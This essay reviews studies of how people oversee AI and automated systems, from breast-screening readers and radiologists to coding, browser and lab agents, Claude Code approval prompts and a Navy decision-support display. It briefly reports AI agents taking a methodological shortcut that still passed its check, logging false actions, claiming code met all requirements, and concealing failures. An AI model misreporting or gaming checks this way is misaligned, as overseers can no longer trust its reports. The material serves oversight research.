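Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that the radiologists understood the AI's output. Before starting, participants studied 50 examples of it and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Of the 104 who later commented on the tool, only two seemed confused about it. But the researchers don't rule out that radiologists reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI's predictions worked. Someone who wrongly believes that an AI is unreliable would reasonably discount its output.

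*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment in which people gave AI recommendations too little weight, so the pattern is not limited to these radiologists.

The radiologists' other error, which is closer to a misreading, was behaving as if the AI's estimate were independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, the AI's adds less information than a separate test would. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, but the researchers calculated that combining the two correctly would have lowered them.

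A radiologist who mistook the AI's estimate for new evidence made a wrong-scope error. The researchers inferred this error from the pattern of estimates and did not ask radiologists what they believed. They had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, but that doesn't make it easy to work out how much the AI's opinion overlaps with the radiologist's own.

### Cancers that the AI flagged and readers dismissed

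Breast-screening studies can count cases in which people overruled a correct AI warning. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and if they disagree, others decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, a step called arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI, using past mammograms from 45,602 women. Pairs drawn from 22 readers arbitrated. Years of follow-up records showed which women had cancer.

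The pairs dismissed the AI's recommendation to recall 93 women who had cancer or later received a diagnosis. In 80 of these cases, the original screening had also missed the cancer, which came to light before or at the next screening round. The AI marked suspicious areas with boxes, and the researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 cases:

| What the AI marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
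| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Not the cancer's correct location | 36 |

In the last group, the AI correctly recommended a recall but marked the wrong place. A reader who looked in the box and saw no cancer judged that part of the output correctly, so counting all 93 cases as dismissals of an accurate output would overstate the problem.

The other cases don't clearly show misreading either. Readers knew the AI recommended a recall, and they disagreed. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI. The AI did not use those images, and readers may have dismissed an area because it had not changed since the earlier mammogram. The display also left out the AI's scores, so readers could not tell a strong warning from a borderline one.

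The readers had good reason to be sceptical. They also overruled the AI in 2,307 cases where it had wrongly recommended recalling a woman without cancer, so they were right in 96% of the 2,400 cases where they overruled it.

Distrust of AI could make readers dismiss correct warnings. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, sometimes hid from second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist. Four second readers each reviewed mammograms from 220 women, with the first reader's marks shown as identical boxes. They dismissed 13 correct AI warnings of cancer. They corrected 19.1% of first readers' errors when they knew the source of the marks, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. Knowing the source seems to have helped them catch mistakes, but these figures don't show whether it also led them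 to dismiss more correct warnings.

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD appears to show stronger resistance to AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI, as a third reader, could send a case to a panel even if both radiologists had judged it normal. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, panels recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the women recalled because of the AI were more likely to have cancer than those recalled because of one radiologist.

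This could mean that panels rejected too many of the AI's warnings. But if they recalled only the women with the most convincing warnings, we would expect more of those women to have cancer, even if the panels were right to reject the other warnings. Researchers need to know how many of the rejected warnings were correct to tell whether the panels were too strict.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on ordinary practice in a German programme, where an AI alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious. Radiologists saw alerts in 2,233 examinations and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156. Some of the women whose alerts were rejected may have had cancers too small to confirm at the time, so counting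 the correct alerts among those rejected requires several years of follow-up, as in the British study.

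## Studies of people supervising AI agents

In breast screening, it can take years to learn which of the AI's warnings were right. Researchers who study coding agents can plant a defect in the agent's work, so they know from the start that it is there. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects and traced how each of 36 people who knew at least basic Python caught or missed them.

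### Faulty code that passed its checks

Each participant completed six short tasks. In each, an agent wrote a function to meet a list of requirements, and the participant could read the code, edit it, run it on any input and question the agent. Participants could hand over the function only after it had passed automatic checks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment described what was wrong. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement that the checks did not test.

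The notice that the silently defective code had passed its checks was true. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Any participant who took the pass as proof that the code was correct was therefore making a wrong-scope error about an accurate output.

In one task, the agent had to add up each member's approved charges and subtract any refunds, but the defective code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero.

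The researchers had usable results for 71 silent-defect tasks, and participants resolved the defect in 28 of them, or 39%.

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Missed: ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Missed: made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Missed: tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Missed: produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
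| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Produced evidence, recognised the defect and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so most of the failures did not come from accepting the pass without looking further. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they misread it. These five are the clearest misreadings in the study because the participants had accurate evidence of the defect. In four tasks, participants read the evidence correctly and recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

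In the remaining failures, participants never saw evidence of the defect. One participant had run some test cases as well as the required checks, and explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to check its own code. If the agent replied that the code met every requirement, a participant who believed it was trusting a false report. These failures therefore can't all count as misreadings of the pass notice.

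After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. For 34 of the 43 unresolved defects, they chose 4 or 5. These ratings suggest that in most of these cases people believed the code was right, rather than handing it over without believing so. One participant, though, admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt "low stakes".

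Participants were almost as confident about unresolved defects as about resolved ones. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 3.5 for unresolved defects and 4.1 for resolved ones. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairs. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish resolved from unresolved defects.

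The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, so it is not a general rate. Nine of 12 people fixed the code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed the code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Advanced programmers resolved more of the defects (57%) than beginners did (17%), although the study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. One participant said an unexpected failure suggested there might be "a trap" and led to more thorough checking. Learning about one's own mistake may work better than a general warning, but participants also had more practice by the second round. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, which gave participants more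 reason for suspicion than a reliable agent would.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that a single success may undo the effect.

The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If those six had resolved one more defect, a standard test would no longer have found a significant difference. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper gives a 40% success rate for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14 of 35, but the successes in the two groups add up to 13.

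The pattern also doesn't fit well with an effect that wears off. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. If the failure had made them more careful for only one task, we would expect the rate to return to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The correct task may have falsely reassured them, or six people may have been too few to give a stable figure.

### Judging statements about code

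Reviewing whole functions is slow, so some researchers have proposed that people review shorter statements about what the code should do. One kind is an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers whether AI-written assertions correctly described functions that the programmers could assume were right.

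The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions about the functions and 51% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They rejected the other 26% of the correct assertions, and for one function, 82% of the programmers rejected the correct assertion. Rejecting a correct assertion is closer to misreading accurate output than accepting an incorrect one is, and a study that counted only how often people accept false output would leave out these rejections.

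Most of the assertions came with a comment in plain English. Some comments accurately described the assertion, even when the assertion was wrong. These accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgement compared with no comment.

Other comments were true but left out one of the conditions in the assertion. With these, programmers were right 54% of the time, significantly less often than with exact comments. They were right 63% of the time with no comment, though Kaufman and colleagues treat that comparison as anecdotal. Programmers were also more confident with incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

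### The effort of checking

In the same experiment, programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted one. That extra effort could wear people down over a long session. In *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 60 people did three Python tasks, using the same language model through three different interfaces or working without AI. AI help made people faster and more accurate and lowered their immediate workload. But stress and fatigue rose over the session, and the effort of checking partly accounted for the rise.

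*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help increased the workload of people trying to understand code, regardless of the size of the code or their experience. It attributes the increase to a second task they took on, comparing the AI's output with their own understanding. The two results may differ because an AI can write part of a program for someone but can't understand it for them.

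Fatigue makes misreading more plausible, but fatigue scores don't measure how often people misread. Pauses are also ambiguous, because someone who pauses may be struggling or reading carefully. Fan and colleagues included pauses in their measure of the burden of checking, but in the silent-defect experiment, people who resolved the defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who did not.

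### Watching an agent use manipulative websites

Someone watching an agent shop online may have to object before it clicks, whereas programmers can test an agent's code before they use it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people supervise agents on websites with 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are manipulative designs such as a pre-ticked box. Participants did some tasks alone. For others, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, with its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as an objection.

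People often did better supervising the agent than working alone. The share who avoided harm rose from 33% to 80% for pre-selected settings and from 46% to 82% for trick questions. Tang and colleagues describe supervision as better for 14 of the 16 patterns, but their figures show an improvement for ten and no difference for four, where everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. People did worse when supervising on the last two, including sites that forced them to register, where avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. The percentages suggest about a dozen people or fewer for each pattern and condition, so the individual figures are rough.

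People avoided more of the manipulation when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they noticed less of it, reporting no dark pattern in 66% of cases compared with 59%. Many had stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them even if they didn't understand how the site was trying to manipulate them. Others looked only at what the agent had selected. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones."

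The recording accurately showed what Operator did, but some of the pages it visited were deceptive, so a participant who believed a false claim on a page was not misreading an accurate output. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest product. The screen showed which product the agent chose but not why, so if that assumption was wrong, the participant had read a reason into an accurate display that did not give one.

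Participants in this study had no real money at stake, and the agent was recorded, so it could not respond to corrections. They may have objected more readily than they would have if stopping the agent had meant finishing the job themselves.

### Supervision in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing agents on routine scientific tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method was to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group.

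The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded, and found the shortcut only when they reviewed how it had reached the answer. They called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The pass was accurate because the numbers were within the margin. Taking it to mean that the agent had followed the laboratory's method was a wrong-scope error. The scientists corrected this error by reading the agent's record, which suggests that the record described the method truthfully.

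In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The plot can still look reasonable, but a scientist who believes the shifted labels has trusted a faulty output.

Ryo, the project's lead researcher, quickly tested such plots by checking whether the left and right legs moved alternately, as they should when a fly walks. The legs may still alternate when every label is off by one frame, so someone who took the alternation to mean that the labels were aligned would be making a wrong-scope error about an accurate sign.

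Reading the full record can catch what a quick test misses, but it takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them would take half an hour at 240 words a minute. The volume is also a problem for beginners. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try two commercial agents and found that most tasks succeeded but the agents' messages overwhelmed people.

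### Developers' shortcuts

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in mid-2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They preferred to agree on a plan with it beforehand, give it small tasks and review the results.

To save time in these reviews, they often treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, as some participants did in the silent-defect experiment. Several recognised that this depended on the quality of the tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. That would be reasonable if the tests covered every requirement, but someone would still have to check that they did.

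Some developers also judged an agent's work by its plan. A plan can accurately state an agent's intended steps, but if the agent then departs from them, an overseer who reads the plan as a record of the work has misread a true statement. The other shortcuts were skimming the agent's output and explanations, and trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had known for about a month. Another developer, however, insisted on reading "every single line".

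Interviews can show why people take such shortcuts, but they can't measure how often the shortcuts fail, because developers can't describe a misreading they never discovered. Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and had generous access to AI tools and support that other developers may lack.

An interview also can't establish whether the agent's report was true. One developer would compare an agent's changes with its explanation and conclude that "it did the right thing based on what it said". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents misrepresented the output of their tools, gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or concealed failures. To check such an account, a developer needs an independent record of what happened.

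### What approval rates leave out

Software companies can observe far more supervision than researchers can, because their products record what users click. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. The figure was 93% when the company launched auto mode, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

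A high approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. Let *b* be the share of requests that users should refuse, *c* the share of those that they do refuse, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that they refuse. If users approve 97% of all requests, then

*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f* = 3%.

Suppose that 30 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of the requests. A careless user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the dangerous requests. Their approval rates therefore don't show which user is careful. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

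Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to a post by Hyrax about Anthropic's data. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. That may be true, but people can also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, and plans may need changing more often than single commands do.

A better test is to include commands that the researchers know are dangerous. In a test that Hyrax describes, people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The 13.6% is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97%, because it measures *c* directly. Auto mode's AI classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Anthropic used its comparison of manual review and auto mode to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result.

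The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who work through 50 prompts may differ from those who stop sooner. Testing the same people with equally obvious dangers early and late in the session would provide stronger evidence.

Users can approve a dangerous command for reasons other than misreading the prompt. Suppose a prompt correctly displays a command that will delete customer records. One user approves it without reading it, another reads it but thinks it will delete only temporary files, and a third understands it but wrongly considers it acceptable. All three leave the same entry in the log, but only the second has misread the prompt. If the agent had described the command as "clear temporary files", the prompt would have contained a false report, and the log would need to preserve that wording for anyone to distinguish this case from a misreading.

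Researchers could separate these cases by occasionally asking people, right after they approve a command, what they expect it to do. The questions would make people more attentive, so researchers would need to ask rarely or compare the results with sessions that had no questions.

An agent's log can record every command without recording which lines its overseer had open or how the overseer interpreted them. Investigators of an incident involving the agent would then face a gap similar to the one the Vincennes inquiry faced with the captain's console.

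## Trials of redesigned displays

Researchers can test whether a new display helps people catch more errors by showing them similar events on the old and new displays and counting the errors they find on each. The US Navy ran such a trial in the 1990s, and a team from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research published three studies of an AI agent's trace in 2026.

Sarter and Woods proposed new cockpit signals and displays. A direct test of them would repeat the 747 experiment with half the pilots using a new design. The comparison here covers naval and agent displays and did not include a search for trials of redesigned aircraft mode displays, so it doesn't show how well those proposals work.

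### The Navy's support display

The Vincennes inquiry had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen. The Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme went further and built a separate display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe its six parts:

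| Part | What it showed | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | One aircraft's speed, altitude, course and distance, clearly labelled | Figures that were hard to pick out |
| Track history | A graph of the aircraft's movements, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Having to remember earlier readings |
| Response manager | The actions due against that aircraft, and when to take them | Forgotten actions |
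| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat, and the assumptions behind each view | Clinging to a first impression |
| Comparison to normal values | Whether each reading was typical of a threat | Comparing readings with typical ones from memory |
| Priority list and alerts | The contacts that needed attention, in order of importance | Overlooked aircraft |

The track history bears most directly on what went wrong aboard the Vincennes. A single altitude reading is often little help in judging whether an aircraft is a threat. Hutchins and colleagues explained that officers generally did not consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and were more wary of one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. The track history graph let an officer see at once whether an aircraft was climbing. A refined version of the display also had an arrow for rising, steady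 or falling altitude, much like the marker Admiral Crowe had wanted, but the trial used an earlier version that may have lacked the arrow.

Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight teams of expert officers in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual screens and two with the new display added. The scenarios presented many ambiguous contacts in a short time. At set moments, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

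With the new display, the teams named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. They did no better late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft were obvious by then. They were significantly more likely to take defensive actions in time against imminent threats, but they issued warnings about as often as before. Morrison and colleagues published the percentages only as bar charts, so the exact size of the improvements is hard to determine.

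The teams also talked less and needed fewer messages to clarify the situation. Questions about an aircraft's speed or altitude became less common, but those about its position on the map did not, because the new display had no link to the map.

With the display, officers tended to refer to aircraft more precisely, and their teammates queried ambiguous orders, such as one with the wrong track number, slightly more often. The difference was not statistically significant, but such queries can catch wrong-object errors. If Captain Rogers did ask about 4474 when he meant the airliner, a teammate who queried the number might have exposed the mistake.

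The evidence on workload is weaker. The researchers say in their summary that the display contributed to lower workload, but they report no measurement of workload. They counted messages and asked officers to rate the display, which scored 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness. The officers may have talked less because they had less work, or because they were busy reading. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, later set out a plan to measure workload with a standard questionnaire. They would compare eight teams that had both the display and extra training with eight that had neither, which could not by itself separate the display's effect from the training's.

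### Better actions without better understanding

The Navy trial shows that the whole package helped, but the researchers could not measure what each part contributed. The trial also does not show that the package corrected misreadings. The priority list ranked the contacts by importance, so a team asked to name the critical ones could have read out the top of the list. That would be useful if the ranking was right, but it would not show that the officers understood the situation better.

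The timelier defensive actions have a similar problem, because the response manager gave officers a list of the actions due. *The Impact of a Response Management Tool* (St. John, 1998) tested how such a list affects people. Sixteen naval officers looked at printed snapshots of air-defence situations for up to 15 seconds each, gave an order if they thought one necessary, and rated the threat from 1 to 7. Some snapshots listed every standard response, while others listed only those suited to the aircraft's presumed type, which were five mild defensive actions for a commercial aircraft.

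The officers could give any order, but for presumed commercial aircraft they tended to choose from the list. Their threat ratings did not change with the list. St. John concluded that the list worked as a memory aid, drawing attention to certain responses without changing how officers interpreted the aircraft. The list influenced highly experienced officers as much as the others. It made no significant difference for presumed enemy aircraft, although it had in an earlier experiment.

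A display can therefore improve what people do without changing their beliefs. That may be enough when the listed actions are right. But if an officer misreads a climbing airliner as a diving fighter, and the system makes the same mistake or the officer enters the wrong identity, the display will promptly list actions suited to a fighter.

Morrison and colleagues also did not report how often teams attacked a harmless aircraft with and without the display, although this was the error that led to the programme. They expected the basis for assessment to make such attacks less likely, and officers rated it highly for that purpose. In a later account of the same trial, *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) wrote that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train their users.

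### Showing more of a system's reasoning

The Navy's designers wanted officers to see the reasons for an assessment, not just an instruction. Hutchins and colleagues cite work by Andre and Wickens in which people understood a system's state more accurately when an aid displayed the state than when it told them what to do. Someone who sees only an instruction has to infer the reason for it. Hutchins and colleagues also cite a study of Army intelligence analysts, who were less inclined to favour evidence for their existing view when a display marked which enemy positions were uncertain.

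Explanations from AI systems have a less encouraging record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites extensive research in which explanations often failed to improve people's understanding, their decisions or their ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. It also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. That analysis covers many kinds of AI help, so it can't isolate the effect of showing a system's reasoning.

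These findings are compatible if the kind of information matters more than the amount. Marking a position as uncertain gives analysts information they lacked, where they might otherwise have made an assumption. A longer explanation may only make an answer sound better, as in the earlier experiment on explanation length.

### Reading a browser agent's full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace lists the agent's plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, with screenshots alongside. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

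In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the agent's plan or take over its browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants affected noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. With only six people, the true rate of noticing could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

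The researchers don't report how the trace worded these estimates. If it labeled the price as an estimate, the people who missed this overlooked or misread a true statement, but if it presented the price as a fact, they believed a false one. A pizza order in the same study is easier to classify. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant read the log correctly and believed the false entry.

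Some people noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another asked for a list of recipes, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and thought that was probably good enough.

The right answer was not always clear. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and three participants who noticed each wanted to handle this differently. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents paid a different price. An agent can report its arithmetic truthfully and still answer a different question from the one the user meant to ask.

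Most participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the details only if something seemed wrong, so they would miss any error that produced a plausible result.

### Three shorter summaries

The second study tested three ways of condensing the trace. One was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. Another was a short text that justified the answer, with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked off those the agent had met, and stated the agent's assumptions. For example, it noted that the agent had assumed a family would bring no guests when it gave the price of a museum membership.

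Participants judged finished tasks, some with correct answers and some with wrong ones. They could still open the full trace. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first study.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

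The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so the list may look much better than the flowchart only because its tasks were easier. Participants could also reply that they had too little information to decide. The researchers accepted this reply as correct for both wrong answers in the text condition, but for only one of the two in each of the other conditions.

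People also spent about a third longer on tasks with the list. They went back to the full trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the text. Some found the list confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events. Perhaps the list helped partly because it was harder to follow, so people went back to the evidence.

Participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. The most common reason they gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's approach seemed sensible, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart can accurately show that an agent searched for hikes and then read their reviews, without showing whether it read them properly. Someone who takes a sensible plan as proof that the agent carried it out correctly makes a wrong-scope error.

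Showing users the agent's process can still reveal a missing step. In one task, a participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, although the question required it. A flowchart makes such an omission easier to spot than a badly executed step, because a badly executed step looks the same as a well-executed one.

### A checklist linked to the trace

For the third study, the researchers combined the most successful parts in a new interface, which kept the full trace and added the list of requirements and assumptions. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the answer contradicted the requirement. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant text and highlighted part of a screenshot.

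Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old trace and four with the new interface, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and which tasks went with which interface, so this comparison is much fairer than the second study's. Participants had about five minutes per task, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

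The table gives each effect in standard deviations, on a scale (Hedges' *g*) where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Old trace | New interface | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | Upper limit 0.12 |
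| Confidence, all judgements | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy came from participants accepting more of the right answers, 22 of 24 with the old trace and all 24 with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24.

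The checklist may still help people find errors. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the new interface would have had to raise the number of errors found from 13 to 21 for a standard test to detect the difference. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Many people also redid tasks themselves on the web, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

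The rise in confidence is the more worrying result. With the old trace, people who accepted an answer gave an average confidence of 5.0 when the answer was right and 3.6 when it was wrong, so low confidence was some indication of an error. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so an overseer could no longer have used low confidence as a cue to check again.

This finding is also uncertain. The interval for missed errors only just excludes zero, and it rests on 11 missed errors with each interface. The calculation treats those judgements as independent, although some probably came from the same people.

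### True ticks and false ones

The third study is also limited in what it can show about misreading, because the researchers wrote the checklists by hand to follow the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Someone who believed that tick was trusting a false statement rather than misreading a true one.

Other missed errors may have been misreadings. In one task, the agent had to name the Apple directors who did not hold top executive posts at their companies when they joined the board. It named only one of the three who qualified. Even if every fact about that director was true, a reader who took the evidence to show that the list was complete would be making a wrong-scope error. One participant said that it was possible to check certain facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

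The results combine both kinds of error, so either could explain the rise in confidence. To separate them, researchers could check every tick against the facts and compare the errors people missed when a tick was false with those they missed when every tick was true. A more accurate checking system might prevent the first group, but the second would remain because readers would still conclude too much from true ticks.

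The study also used handwritten checklists, so it tested the idea more than a working product. In practice, a second AI model would have to write them, and it would make its own mistakes.

### Errors found, speed and preference

The Navy's display improved detection, at least of the contacts that mattered early in a scenario. The agent checklist improved detection only in the study with unmatched tasks. In the balanced study, the checklist may have saved time and probably raised confidence.

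One likely reason for the difference is that the added information came from different sources. The Navy's track history drew on radar data, so officers didn't have to remember it. The agent checklist mostly rearranged the agent's own account of its work, so it could direct people to evidence but could not independently contradict a false claim. Other possible reasons are that the trials counted different things and that the naval officers were experts working under time pressure who could not redo the sensors' work, while the people judging the agent could often look up the answer.

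Users' preferences would have been a poor guide to these results. In the second agent study, participants ranked the full trace last overall, but the eight whom the researchers asked about checking ranked it most helpful for that. In the third, participants praised the links and relied heavily on the requirements but did not find more errors. The Navy's designers dropped the comparison to normal values from their next version because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, although the trial could not show whether it had helped.

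Confidence is no better as a substitute, as the silent-defect experiment also found. Speed is worth having only if people still find the errors.

Preference matters in one respect, because an overseer who hates a display may stop using it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with experience in computer science and psychology to check an AI's grading of student tests and then design a better interface on paper. Many had checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful part in the work and contact with other overseers. Such workshops can reveal why people disengage, but a paper design can't be used to measure how many grading errors overseers would catch with it.

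Trials that count the errors overseers find also need to count the correct answers they reject, because someone who rejects every answer finds all the errors but is no use as an overseer. The agent studies avoided this problem by including correct answers. For the Navy's display, the equivalent would be counting both the attacks that teams failed to stop and the harmless aircraft they fired on.

A good result may not last when the system behind the display changes. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that AI agents weaken the assumptions behind them, including the assumption that people can supervise the system. They left testing supervision to later work, partly because researchers must know how well an agent performs before they can judge whether people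 rely on it appropriately. The third Magentic-UI study used recorded runs of GPT-5. A newer agent would make fewer or different errors, and people who had learned where to look for the old errors might miss the new ones.

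## What oversight interfaces for AI agents need

Few trials have tested displays on people who oversee AI agents, so designers borrow from cockpits, warships and control rooms. The argument is that agents' displays are ambiguous in the same ways as older ones and the people reading them have the same limits, so the same remedies should work.

### From older automation to agents

The claim about ambiguity holds up well. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, can end by itself. Anthropic says the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode also suspends any rule that would let the agent run almost any command, and restores it when the user changes mode. The same line in a settings file therefore has different effects depending on the mode.

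Approval prompts can lead to wrong-scope errors. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" is accurate and looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

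People can also be wrong about who is acting. In 88 of the 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), people did not know they were dealing with an AI, or did not know its role or authority.

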